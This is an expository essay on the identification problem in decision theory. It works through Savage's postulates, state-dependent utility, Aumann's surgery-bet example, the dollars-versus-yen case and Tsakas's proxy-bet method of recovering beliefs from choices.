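# Separating beliefs from values in observed choices

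## What observed choices reveal and what they leave open

Any choice under uncertainty depends on both the chooser's beliefs and the chooser's values. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet, and someone who sees only the umbrella cannot tell which. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have tried to infer beliefs and values from choices, and more recently so have researchers who build machines that learn people's goals by watching them. Economists call the difficulty of separating the two an *identification problem*. An analyst has identified a quantity when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Choices usually do not identify beliefs and values, because different pairs of them predict exactly the same behaviour. Such pairs are *observationally equivalent*.

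The subject grew out of attempts to define probability. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who between 1931 and 1954 tried to infer a person's probabilities from their preferences, above all from their bets. Their theory is still the standard one, and it shows the ambiguity between beliefs and values most clearly.

### Expected utility

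A farmer is deciding whether to buy drought insurance that costs $35 and pays $100 if there is a drought. Decision theorists call each of the two possibilities, drought and no drought, a *state*. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. Buying the insurance is the act "gain $65 in a drought, lose $35 otherwise", and declining it is the act "gain or lose nothing in either state".

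The farmer's beliefs enter as a *subjective probability*, a number for how likely the farmer takes each state to be, whatever its true chance. The farmer's values enter as a *utility*, a number for how much each outcome is worth to the farmer. *Expected utility* combines them: multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up. For an act f that gives the outcome f(s) in state s,

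EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Suppose the farmer thinks a drought is 40% likely and values every dollar equally. Buying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 65 − 0.6 × 35 = 5, and declining has 0, so the farmer buys. The farmer would pay any premium up to $40.

### Savage's theorem

Savage, an American statistician, ran this calculation backwards. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he assumed only a person's ranking of acts, with no probabilities or utilities, and listed conditions, which he called postulates, that the ranking should meet. He proved that anyone whose ranking meets them all chooses as if maximising expected utility, with some utility function u and some probability p. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale. The probability is unique only if u gives an outcome the same number in every state.

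Savage's first postulate is that the person can compare any two acts and does so without cycles. The second is that when two acts give the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect the comparison. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. As Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) retell the story in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, he finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys without knowing who will win.

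The third and fourth postulates tie choices to beliefs. The third requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. If the farmer prefers $100 to $50 outright, then the farmer must also prefer an act that gives $100 in a drought to an otherwise identical act that gives $50 in a drought. This sounds trivial for money, but it can fail for other goods. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give the example of a fur coat and a short-sleeved shirt, whose ranking reverses when the weather changes.

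Savage's fourth postulate requires that the size of the prize not change which event a person prefers to bet on. A farmer who would rather bet on a drought than on no drought for a $10 prize must also prefer to bet on a drought when the prize is $1,000. Savage needed this because he defined "thinks more likely" as "would rather bet on", and the definition would give contradictory results if the preferred bet changed with the prize.

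Sensible people can violate Savage's fourth postulate. Imagine a farmer who thinks drought and no drought equally likely, and whose utility for a prize of x thousand dollars is x in an ordinary year but the square root of x in a drought. The farmer would bet on drought for a prize of $250, which has a utility of 0.5 in a drought and 0.25 in an ordinary year. For a prize of $4,000, the farmer would bet on no drought, because the utilities are 2 in a drought and 4 in an ordinary year. The farmer's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the farmer's attitude to risk depends on whether there is a drought. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, uses a case of this form to argue that the fourth postulate is needed for measuring beliefs through bets but is not a requirement of rationality. De Finetti could infer beliefs from bets only for people who were neutral to risk, while Savage allowed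 any attitude to risk that stays the same in every state.

Two more of Savage's axioms are technical. One rules out a person who is indifferent between everything. The other lets the analyst divide the states into events so small that changing the outcome on any one of them never reverses a strict preference. This makes it possible to derive numerical probabilities from an ordering of events, but it also requires infinitely many states. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that the other axioms already imply the third postulate. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, later corrected the wording of two axioms in that note, but the proof still holds.

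### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached the same result much more simply in 1963, by letting people choose among lotteries with known odds as well as bets on uncertain events. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe the known odds as a yardstick for the unknown ones. In Anscombe and Aumann's metaphor, an act is a horse race with unknown odds, and the winner determines which roulette wheel, with known odds, the person spins.

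They assumed that people follow expected utility when the odds are known, which an earlier theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had justified. They also assumed that people do not care whether the race or the wheel comes first, and that preferences satisfy *monotonicity*, meaning that an act is at least as good overall as another if it gives at least as good a lottery in every state. These assumptions allow a direct definition of the subjective probability of a state. The farmer chooses between a prize if there is a drought and the same prize if a wheel stops in a red zone, and the zone is widened or narrowed until the farmer has no preference. If that happens when the zone covers 40% of the wheel, the farmer's probability of drought is 40%. Most later work in decision theory uses this set-up because it requires only a handful of states.

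Monotonicity takes the place of Savage's third and fourth postulates. It requires the same ranking of lotteries in every state, so the person's tastes cannot change with the state.

### Why the same bets fit many beliefs

Now take two farmers. Ruth thinks a drought 25% likely, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought, when she has to buy in feed for her cattle. Tom thinks a drought 40% likely and values a dollar the same in every year. An act that gives a dollars in a drought and b dollars otherwise is worth

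- to Ruth, 0.25 × 2a + 0.75 × b = 0.5a + 0.75b
- to Tom, 0.4 × a + 0.6 × b = 0.4a + 0.6b

Ruth's figure is always 1.25 times Tom's. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so Ruth and Tom rank all possible acts the same way. Each will pay up to $40 for the insurance.

The general argument is just as short. Write u(s,x) for the utility of outcome x in state s, so that utility may now depend on the state. Start with a person whose beliefs are p and whose utility is u, with no state ruled out. Pick any other probabilities q that also give every state some chance, and define a new utility

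v(s,x) = p(s) · u(s,x) / q(s).

Then p(s)u(s,x) = q(s)v(s,x) in every state and for every outcome. Expected utility is a sum of these products, so the pairs (p,u) and (q,v) give every act the same expected utility, and no choice between acts can be evidence for one pair over the other. In Tom's case, v is 1.25 per dollar in both states, so the products are 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, the same as under (p,u).

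Since q was arbitrary, Ruth and Tom have company:

| Believed chance of drought | Worth of a dollar in a drought, relative to other years | Highest premium for $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | $40 |
| 25% | 2 | $40 |
| 40% | 1 | $40 |
| 80% | 1/6 | $40 |

The roulette wheel does not help, because the prize is worth twice as much to Ruth in a drought. If she wins it with chance w on the wheel, drought or no drought, it is worth w × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 1.25w to her. If she gets it only in a drought, it is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. She is indifferent between the two when w is 0.4, so the method puts her probability of drought at 40% when it is 25%.

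None of this contradicts Savage's theorem. Ruth meets all his conditions on preferences. She prefers more money in every state, and the size of a prize never changes which event she backs. Savage's uniqueness result selects the only row of the table in which utility is the same in every state, which is Tom's. Tsakas attributes the confusion to two similar phrases. State-independent *preferences* are a pattern in choices that guarantees some state-independent utility fits them. State-independent *utility* is the further claim that this utility is the person's true one. As Tsakas (2021) explains in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, an analyst can test the pattern with ordinary choice data but needs other data to test the claim. The economist Edi Karni has criticised Savage's programme for this gap since the 1990s.

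According to Baccelli, bets establish very little about a person's beliefs if utility may vary freely with the state. If a person's choices show that they care what they get in some event, then they give that event a probability above zero. But the choices don't even establish which of two events the person thinks more likely.

### Too little data

An onlooker who recorded every choice Ruth and Tom could ever make still couldn't tell them apart. Ordinary observers also see only a few choices, so they can't separate beliefs from values even when everyone agrees that utility is the same in every state.

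Suppose that a farmer with $10,000 in savings turns down a new crop that would earn $9,600 in an ordinary year and lose $9,600 in a drought. Beliefs or values could explain the refusal. The farmer may value every dollar equally but think a drought is 55% likely, and so expect to lose $960 on average. Or the farmer may think a drought is only 40% likely and expect to gain $1,920 on average, but dislike risk. If this second farmer's utility is the square root of wealth, keeping the savings has a utility of 100, while planting the crop has an expected utility of 0.6 × 140 + 0.4 × 20 = 92, so this farmer also refuses.

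In this example, one more observation distinguishes the pessimist from the risk-averse farmer. If both are offered the same crop on a hundredth of the land, with $96 to gain or lose, the pessimist refuses again, expecting to lose money on average at any size. The risk-averse farmer accepts, because square-root utility is almost a straight line over so small a range.

With enough bets, an analyst can do this systematically. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, by Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, uses outcome midpoints, which are amounts halfway in value between two others. For the square-root farmer, $2,500 is halfway between nothing and $10,000. If bets on different events give the same midpoints, the analyst can measure utility separately from beliefs. But this check cannot resolve Ruth's kind of ambiguity. Her midpoint, like Tom's, is $5,000 both in a drought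 and in any other year, because doubling every value in one state doesn't change the midpoints.

More choices of the same sort will separate pessimism from risk aversion, but dealing with stakes that differ across states requires either an assumption or a different kind of data. Both problems often occur together. When a researcher pays someone for an accurate probability, the answer amounts to a single choice from a menu of acts. Tsakas points out that the usual payment formulas therefore require the person to be risk-neutral and to have state-independent utility.

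### When the ambiguity matters

Early decision theorists were mostly unconcerned by this. According to Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, they saw state-independent utility as a convenient normalisation. On this view, the probabilities that come with it need not be anyone's actual beliefs, because the predicted choices are the same. They were right as far as predicting choices goes. An insurer who wants to know how many farmers will buy at $38 can treat Ruth as if she were Tom without changing the prediction.

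But suppose a neighbour wants Ruth's opinion of the weather, and she is the best judge of it in the valley. Anyone who infers her forecast from her insurance will get 40% when she believes 25%. Baccelli describes a worse case, in which a political expert is sure that a certain candidate will win but dreads it so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did. She would bet against him even though she is sure he will win. Bets can also be distorted without strong feelings. A property expert who already owns houses has a stake in next year's prices, and so does a fund manager with a portfolio that outsiders cannot see.

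Judgements about people's welfare also depend on separating beliefs from values. Suppose droughts actually come one year in four and the insurance costs $30 a year. Ruth and Tom both buy it. It returns $25 a year on average, so each loses $5 a year in cash. Tom buys it because of a mistaken belief, and an adviser would help him by correcting it. Ruth knows the true drought rate, but the payout arrives when cash is worth double to her, so the insurance is a good purchase and talking her out of it would harm her.

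Predicting behaviour after beliefs change is a subtler case, because new evidence does not always separate beliefs from values. Suppose a dry winter comes, and both farmers think such a winter is twice as likely before a drought as before an ordinary year. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the odds of drought double for each of them. Ruth moves from 25% to 40% and Tom from 40% to about 57%. They still bet alike, because each now gives a dollar paid in a drought four-thirds the weight of a dollar paid in an ordinary year. They start to bet differently once both assign drought the same probability. If the weather service announces a 10% chance of drought and both farmers accept it, Ruth will pay up to about $18 for the insurance and Tom only $10. At a premium of $15, she buys it and he does not, although they had always made the same choices before.

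## A husband's bet on his wife's operation, and the limits of Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem picks out one belief from many by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann, who had simplified the theorem with Anscombe in 1963, came to doubt this assumption and wrote to Savage about it in 1971. The letters stayed private until the economist Jacques Drèze published them in a book of essays in 1987.

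Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) describes a man who loves his wife and would find life much less worth living without her. She has to have a dangerous operation, and he thinks her chances are even. Someone offers him $100 if he wins a bet, which he can place either on her survival or on a coin landing heads. He bets on her survival, because he would have little use for the money if she died, and the coin could land heads even then. By Savage's definition of "more likely", this choice means he thinks she is more likely to survive than the coin is to land heads, although he actually thinks the two equally likely.

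The error can be large. If her death would halve the value of money to him, he would bet on her survival rather than on the coin even if he thought she had only a 40% chance of surviving.

### Savage's reply

Savage accepted that the problem was serious, but Tsakas quotes him as willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

Savage had already proposed a way to deal with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined a person on the way to a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both, and who doesn't know whether the friends will meet at a beach or near some tennis courts. The suit is better at the beach and the racket is better at the courts, so the ranking of the two purchases changes with the state, which Savage's third postulate forbids. Savage answered that the real outcomes are experiences, such as a swim with friends, or sitting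 on a beach with a new tennis racket while everyone else swims. A person's ranking of these experiences need not change with the state.

The same move in Aumann's example makes the wife's fate part of each outcome. "$100" becomes two outcomes, "$100 and she is alive" and "$100 and she is dead". The husband values them differently, but the utility of each doesn't depend on the state.

The difficulty is that Savage's theorem requires the person to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. Suppose the only sums at stake are $0 and $100. There are then four outcomes, since each sum can come with her alive or dead. An act assigns one of the four to each of the two states, so there are sixteen acts. Only four of these make sense, because she must be dead if the operation kills her and alive if it doesn't. The other twelve include "she is alive and he has $100, whether or not the operation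 kills her".

Savage's method depends on bets that make no sense. To find out whether the husband thinks his wife's death is more likely than heads, an analyst needs a prize that is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies. "She is alive and he has $100" qualifies because it specifies that she is alive. But a bet that gives him this prize if she dies is impossible, since she would have to be both dead and alive.

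Savage knew that his theory contained such acts and was willing to tolerate them. In his reply to Aumann, he admitted that it might sound grotesque to say he would not mind being hanged as long as it did not damage his health or reputation. But he wanted a language in which one could say this, so that the theory could deal with the danger of being hanged.

Leaving out the impossible acts doesn't help, because then no outcome can occur in more than one state. The analyst has nothing to hold constant across states, and the rescaling of the previous section again allows any probabilities. Burkhard Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts* considers three ways of handling what it calls incoherent acts, and concludes that each limits what an experimenter can learn about beliefs from choices. In *States and Contingencies*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) find a related problem in the states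 themselves. Much of the power of Savage's theory comes from states that resolve all uncertainty, but such full descriptions can make a person's preferences impossible to observe. They propose coarser descriptions, called contingencies, which leave some uncertainty open but over which an analyst could in principle observe preferences.

Baccelli also objects that redescription succeeds too easily. Savage made state-independence a postulate that a person's preferences might violate, but no preferences can violate it if the analyst always writes the state into the outcome. Redescription also hides real cases of state-dependence, such as the effect of illness on the value of money, which insurance economists study in its own right. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat this use of redescription as one instance of a general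 strategy for defending the axioms of decision theory against counterexamples.

### Four husbands

If redescription fails, could an analyst at least notice that something is wrong? Baccelli's answer depends on what the husband would do with money after his wife's death. In his example, the husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his opinion is worth having. Mrs. Smith may rely on that opinion to decide whether to have the operation, and she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

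In every version, x dollars have a utility of x to Mr. Smith if his wife lives. The versions differ in the utility of x dollars to him if she dies.

| Mr. Smith | Utility of $x if she dies | Chance of her death, in his opinion | What his bets indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | The answer changes with the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
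| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If his wife died, the cautious husband would lose her support, give up his ambitions and become averse to risk, like the farmer in the previous section whose attitude to risk depended on the drought. Suppose he can bet either that she survives and a draw with one chance in five comes up, which he thinks 10% likely, or that she dies, which he thinks 50% likely. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he prefers the first. With a $9 prize, the first is worth 0.9 and the second 1.5, so he prefers the second. This breaks Savage's fourth postulate. The decision theorist will notice if she varies the prize, but may not if she uses only one. If she inferred his beliefs by comparing a bet on his wife's death with bets on a roulette wheel, she would get a probability of 1 in 11 with $100 prizes and 1 in 4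 with $9 prizes.

Such people need not be unusual. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, use the same pattern to describe a buyer of life insurance. He may be more averse to risk for his heirs than for himself, because he can cope better with a financial loss while he is alive.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would devote himself to prayer, and money would be a burden to him. A dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and −1 if she dies, and he thinks she has two chances in three of surviving. A sure $1 is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, so he prefers more money to less. But a $1 bet on her death is worth −1/3, and a bet on something impossible is worth 0. Since he would rather bet on the impossible event, by Savage's definition he thinks it more likely than his wife's death.

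This husband breaks the third postulate, because he prefers $1 to nothing overall but would rather have nothing than $1 if she dies. He still satisfies the fourth, because the size of the prize never changes which event he would rather bet on. To him, a bet of x dollars on an event is worth x times a number that depends only on the event. Baccelli uses the case to show that a person can break the third postulate without breaking the fourth, which the literature had not pointed out.

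He also calls the third postulate the only one that the ascetic husband breaks. That cannot be right, because Hartmann later proved that the other postulates imply the third, so the husband must break at least one of them too. He breaks the seventh, which Savage added to deal with acts that have infinitely many outcomes. It requires that if you like one act at least as much as each outcome that another might give you, you like the first act at least as much as the second. The husband likes a sure $1 at least as much as either outcome of the bet "$1 if she lives, nothing if she dies". Yet he prefers the bet to the sure $1, because it spares him the money when he wouldn't want it.

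The devastated husband would care about nothing if his wife died. He is like the expert in the previous section who dreaded a candidate's victory. His preferences satisfy every postulate of Savage's theorem, which assigns her death a probability of zero. An event is *null* for a person if they don't care what they receive when it happens. Savage took every null event to be one that the person thinks won't happen. Baccelli calls events of that kind cognitively null, and distinguishes them from conatively null events, which the person thinks quite possible but in which no prize matters to them. We can't tell the two apart from bets. If the operation could also end in a partial recovery, the devastated husband's bets might show how likely he thinks a partial recovery is compared with a full one, provided that money is worth the same to him in both, but they wouldn't show how likely he thinks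 his wife is to die.

The downhearted husband would carry on if his wife died, but he would enjoy everything half as much. He thinks her chances are even, so a bet of $100 on her survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him. The same prize on a roulette wheel that wins with chance w is worth w × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 75w. He too satisfies every postulate, and he is indifferent between the two bets when w is 2/3. The decision theorist therefore tells Mrs. Smith that her husband gives her two chances in three, rather than one in two.

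The dramatic cases are therefore safer. If the decision theorist offers an ascetic or cautious husband enough different bets, she can detect the problem and tell Mrs. Smith that she has no answer. With a devastated or downhearted husband, she gets a precise but wrong number, and further bets on the operation would give her no reason to doubt it.

### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem arises even without feelings like Mr. Smith's. Money may therefore not have a steady value even in ordinary business.

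Suppose a trader doesn't know whether a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow. She can choose one of three tickets, each of which pays $1 at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two, and she is indifferent between them. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at all three rates will conclude that she thinks the rates equally likely.

A second analyst keeps accounts in yen. In his books, the first ticket pays 100 yen if the rate is 100, the second pays 125 yen if the rate is 125, and the third pays 150 yen if the rate is 150. They are the same tickets, so she is still indifferent. But if a yen is worth the same to her in every state, then

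p₁ × 100 = p₂ × 125 = p₃ × 150.

The probabilities must be in proportion to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150 and add up to 1, so they are about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

| Yen per dollar | Ticket in dollars | Same ticket in yen | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 125 | $1 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 150 | $1 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

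Both analysts find her choices coherent, and each derives a "unique" probability from them. If a bank asked for her average forecast of the exchange rate, the first analyst would report 125 yen to the dollar and the second about 122.

An analyst who offered her both currencies as prizes would see her ranking change with the state. She would rather have 110 yen than $1 if the rate is 100 yen to the dollar, but would rather have the $1 if the rate is 150. This breaks the third postulate, so dollars and yen cannot both be constant in value. But it doesn't establish which one is, if either. For a trader who spends her money in Zurich, the value of both may vary. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities vary with the conventional choice of a *numéraire*, the economists' term for the unit in which one measures value.

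### Small worlds

Savage had come across a version of this puzzle. He called the full set of ways the world might turn out the *grand world*. Nobody considers all of it when making a decision, and people instead use a *small world* that ignores most distinctions. An outcome in the small world, such as owning a convertible, is an act in the grand world, because its consequences depend on things the small world leaves out, such as the weather.

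Savage showed that the choices in a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still yield different probabilities from those of the grand world. He called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and used the word microcosm only for one whose probabilities also match the grand world's. He thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead anyone, but he couldn't find a practical test for one and admitted this was a reason for caution.

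For example, suppose a skier thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pacific Ocean will be unusually warm this winter. He thinks the chance of snow at his resort is 80% if it is and 40% if it isn't, and ski passes are worthless to him without snow. If he bets on the ocean for ski passes, betting on a warm ocean gives him a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of winning passes he can use, and betting against it gives him a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance. In a small world that contains only the two ocean states and various numbers of ski passes, his choices are consistent, but Savage's theorem gives a warm ocean a probability of 2/3. If he bets for money that is worth the same to him with or without snow, the theorem gives the right answer of 50%.

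Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued that Savage's puzzle and theirs are the same. In both, two models of one person's preferences disagree about probabilities because they hold different things constant. This makes Savage's confidence hard to share. Money is something like a ski pass, since its usefulness depends on what it will buy and whom one can spend it on. A list of states rarely covers everything that affects those, and in Mr. Smith's case the missing detail is easy to see.

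### Karni's critique

Edi Karni's criticism starts from the fact that Savage's postulates require only state-independent preferences, but his probability is unique only if utility is state-independent too.

He puts it in terms of *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state, such as $100 whatever happens. Savage's theorem treats a constant act as one that gives constant utility. According to Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, this is a convention with no meaning in terms of choices, because no choice could refute it. Suppose that beliefs are real psychological states, that a probability can measure them, and that a person obeys all of Savage's postulates. That person's choices among acts still couldn't show whether Savage's probability is the one that measures the beliefs, and in the downhearted husband's case it isn't.

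Karni also objects to the postulates because they exclude people like the cautious husband. He thinks theorists accepted this loss of generality largely for the sake of an elegant formula, and he calls this "not good scholarship".

Savage's probability depends on a convention, yet people treat it as a fact about the person. The zero point and unit of his utility function are arbitrary too, but nobody minds, because nobody takes them for such facts. People call the probability the person's degree of belief, and Bayesian statisticians, who start from a probability and revise it as data come in, cite Savage for the claim that anyone whose choices are coherent has one. Baccelli calls state-independent utility "a metaphysical commitment of sorts" and adds that simplicity won't justify it. Simplicity can justify an assumption that is roughly true, such as that people follow expected utility, but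 state-independent utility cannot be roughly true of the choices, because they would be identical without it.

The problem is older than Savage's theory. Ramsey tried to begin with an event he called ethically neutral, meaning that the person does not care for its own sake whether it happens. If the person is equally willing to bet on the event or against it, the event should have a probability of one half, and one can build a scale of probabilities from there. Baccelli's 2019 paper shows that the bets alone don't justify this step. Equal willingness to bet either way fits a probability of one half if money is worth the same whether or not the event happens, but it also fits a probability of one third if money is worth twice as much when the event happens. To exclude the second reading, the analyst needs to know from something other than the bets that the person has no stake in the event.

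Other methods of measuring beliefs don't always agree with Savage's, so agreement between methods can't remove the difficulty. Karni and Philippe Mongin compared several in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000). One method uses additional, hypothetical preferences to measure how utility varies with the state. Even when a person's ordinary preferences are state-independent, this method may give different probabilities from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem.

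### Is the convention harmless?

The usual reply is that none of this matters for predicting what people will do. That is correct for a fixed set of bets, and the farmers Ruth and Tom also kept betting alike after a dry winter made both think a drought more likely. Karni and Schmeidler point out that, in general, two analysts who start with different probabilities for the same person and apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence will predict the same preferences, because the rule multiplies the weight of each state by the same factor in both models.

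Karni, who co-wrote that result, also found a case where the reply fails. In his example, an insurer's customer can take care to avoid a loss, but this takes effort that the insurer cannot observe. Even if the insurer's model fits all the customer's present preferences, it may assign him the wrong probabilities and so mispredict his preferences after new information arrives. The insurer may then offer him a revised policy that he is glad to accept but that gives him no reason to take care.

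Ruth's case shows how effort can matter. She thinks a drought is 25% likely, and a dollar is worth two units to her in a drought and one in other years. An analyst wrongly attributes Tom's beliefs and values to her, with a 40% chance of drought and a dollar worth one unit in every year. Suppose Ruth will do a day's digging for $60 and no less, and digging is equally unpleasant whether or not a drought follows. A sure dollar is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 units to her, so the digging has a disutility of 75 units. The analyst, who thinks a sure dollar is worth one unit to her, calculates a disutility of 60.

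Now Ruth could spend a day digging a channel on her own land that would save her $100 in a drought. The channel is worth 0.25 × 2 × 100 = 50 units to her, less than the 75 units of disutility from digging it. The analyst puts the channel's value at 40 and the disutility of digging at 60, and correctly predicts that she won't dig.

The dry winter then doubles the odds of drought. Ruth's probability rises to 40%, so the channel is worth 0.4 × 2 × 100 = 80 units to her, and she digs. In the analyst's model, her probability rises to 57%, so the channel is worth 57 units against a cost of 60, and she doesn't dig. The model had correctly predicted all her earlier choices, including what she would charge for her labour.

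The prediction failed because the analyst held both the value of money and the unpleasantness of digging constant across states, and for Ruth only one of them is constant. He could repair the model by supposing that digging is less unpleasant when a drought follows. That would restore the equivalence, but he would have had no reason to suppose it before the prediction failed. So the convention is harmless for predicting bets, and remains so when evidence changes, as long as nothing else in the model has a fixed value that the analyst compares with money. Decisions about effort, health or leisure often involve such a comparison.

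### Is there a belief to find?

Someone could accept all this and still deny that Savage was wrong about Mr. Smith, on the grounds that a subjective probability is only a parameter in a model of choice. The model with a 2/3 chance of survival fits Mr. Smith's bets, and on this view he has no separate "real" belief that could be 1/2 instead. De Finetti and Savage encouraged this view by defining probability through bets. Tsakas, who treats the actual belief as real but unobservable, says that some of the literature rejects the idea of an actual belief altogether.

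The view is coherent, and no experiment with bets could refute it, but its defenders may not want to accept its consequences. Two models fit the currency trader's choices equally well, so on this view she has no opinion about the exchange rate, only one opinion in dollars and another in yen. Nothing could make either the right one to report to the bank. Savage's probability is "unique" only after someone has picked a currency, so its uniqueness doesn't settle which opinion she should report.

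Economic theory would also lose some results. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1965 that anyone who dislikes risk will put at least a little money into a risky investment if, and only if, its expected gain is positive. The expected gain depends on the investor's probabilities. If utility may depend on the state, many sets of probabilities fit the same investor's choices, and the gain may be positive under one set and negative under another. Karni and Schmeidler restore the theorem by choosing one set for the purpose. They rescale the utilities so that, at the investor's current wealth, an extra dollar is worth the same in every state, and use the probabilities that go with those utilities.

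They say clearly that these probabilities need not be the investor's beliefs, and the cautious husband's case confirms it. If he has $400, an extra dollar is worth one unit if his wife lives and about 1/40 of a unit if she dies, so the rescaled probability of her death is 1 in 41. If he loses $300, an extra dollar is worth about 1/20 of a unit if she dies, and the rescaled probability rises to 1 in 21. If these were his beliefs, he would think her chance of dying had roughly doubled because he lost money. The rescaled probabilities are perfectly good for stating a theorem about investment but absurd as an account of what a surgeon thinks about an operation, and it is hard to say why without referring to what he thinks.

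The convention also implies, oddly, that Mr. Smith doesn't mind whether his wife lives or dies, if an analyst takes Savage's version of his utility literally, because "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" have the same utility. Tsakas makes this point about a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. A theorist who reads the state-independent utility as her true one must conclude that she is indifferent to his recovery. Theorists who refuse to speak of true utilities can avoid this conclusion, but they can't conclude from her bets that she wants him to recover either.

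Tsakas also gives a case in which researchers need to assume that people have beliefs behind their bets. Psychologists suspect that Democrats and Republicans disagree about who will win an election partly because each side believes what it would like to be true. An experimenter who tests this uses bets to find out what the two groups think. If Democrats value money more in a world where their candidate has won, they will bet on him more readily than their opinion of his chances warrants, and the bets will exaggerate the wishful thinking. The bets can exaggerate it only if Democrats have an opinion of his chances that is distinct from how they bet.

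The best reason to think that beliefs exist is that there is also evidence about them outside betting. Mr. Smith can write a prognosis in a patient's notes, be surprised by a result, and give reasons for his estimate that another surgeon could check. If he writes "even chances" for a hundred similar patients who are strangers to him, and about fifty of them survive, it would be perverse to infer from his bets that he gives his wife a 2/3 chance of survival. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he may be less clear-headed about his wife than about strangers, and what people write down may be careless or insincere. But these are ordinary doubts about whether he has reported his belief correctly.

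The decision theorist Robert Nau accepts part of this. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, he holds that a "true probability" makes sense only if one takes it as basic and learns it from what people say, with no further evidence to support it. He would rather drop true probabilities and use the products of probability and utility, which choices do determine. Drèze preferred to rely on choices, and argued that they can fix a person's probability for an event only if the person has some influence over whether it happens. Baccelli disputes that influence is necessary. But Mr. Smith has no influence over the operation, so on Drèze's view his bets cannot settle what he believes, and on Nau's view Mrs. Smith can only ask him what he believes.

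## A bet on a clinical trial, and other ways to recover beliefs when stakes differ

Mrs. Smith can ask her husband what he thinks, but his bets on the operation can't confirm his answer. Tsakas, an economist at Maastricht University, proposes having people bet instead on what he calls a *proxy*, something that is connected with the event they care about but doesn't matter to them for its own sake.

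### The wife's two bets

In his example, a man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that has paralysed him, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife will pay up to $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, this would imply that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her, so her real estimate may be much lower.

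Now suppose that he joins a trial of a new drug. A coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo, and only the organisers know the result. His wife still cares whether he recovers. But once she knows that, it makes no difference to her which pills he had, so the analyst can have her bet on the pills. The analyst offers her a choice between two prizes:

- $100 if he recovers and had the placebo
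- $100 if he recovers and a roulette wheel stops in a red zone

As in Anscombe and Aumann's method, the analyst adjusts the zone until she has no preference between the two prizes. Suppose this happens when the zone covers 25% of the wheel. If r is her probability that he recovers and m is the worth of a dollar to her if he does, the first prize is worth r × (chance of placebo if he recovers) × 100m to her, and the second is worth r × 0.25 × 100m. These values are equal, so r and m cancel, and she must think that if he recovers, there is a 25% chance that he had the placebo. Two similar prizes that pay only if he stays paralysed give the chance she assigns to placebo in that case, say 56.25%.

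She also knows that the overall chance of a placebo is 50%. Her two answers must average out to that, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

r × 0.25 + (1 − r) × 0.5625 = 0.5

The solution is r = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2. Multiplying through gives her probability for every combination of pills and health:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
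| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The analyst wants to know what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial, but the 20% allows for the chance that the drug will help. A placebo should change nothing, so her earlier belief is the same as her current belief given that he has the placebo, which is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

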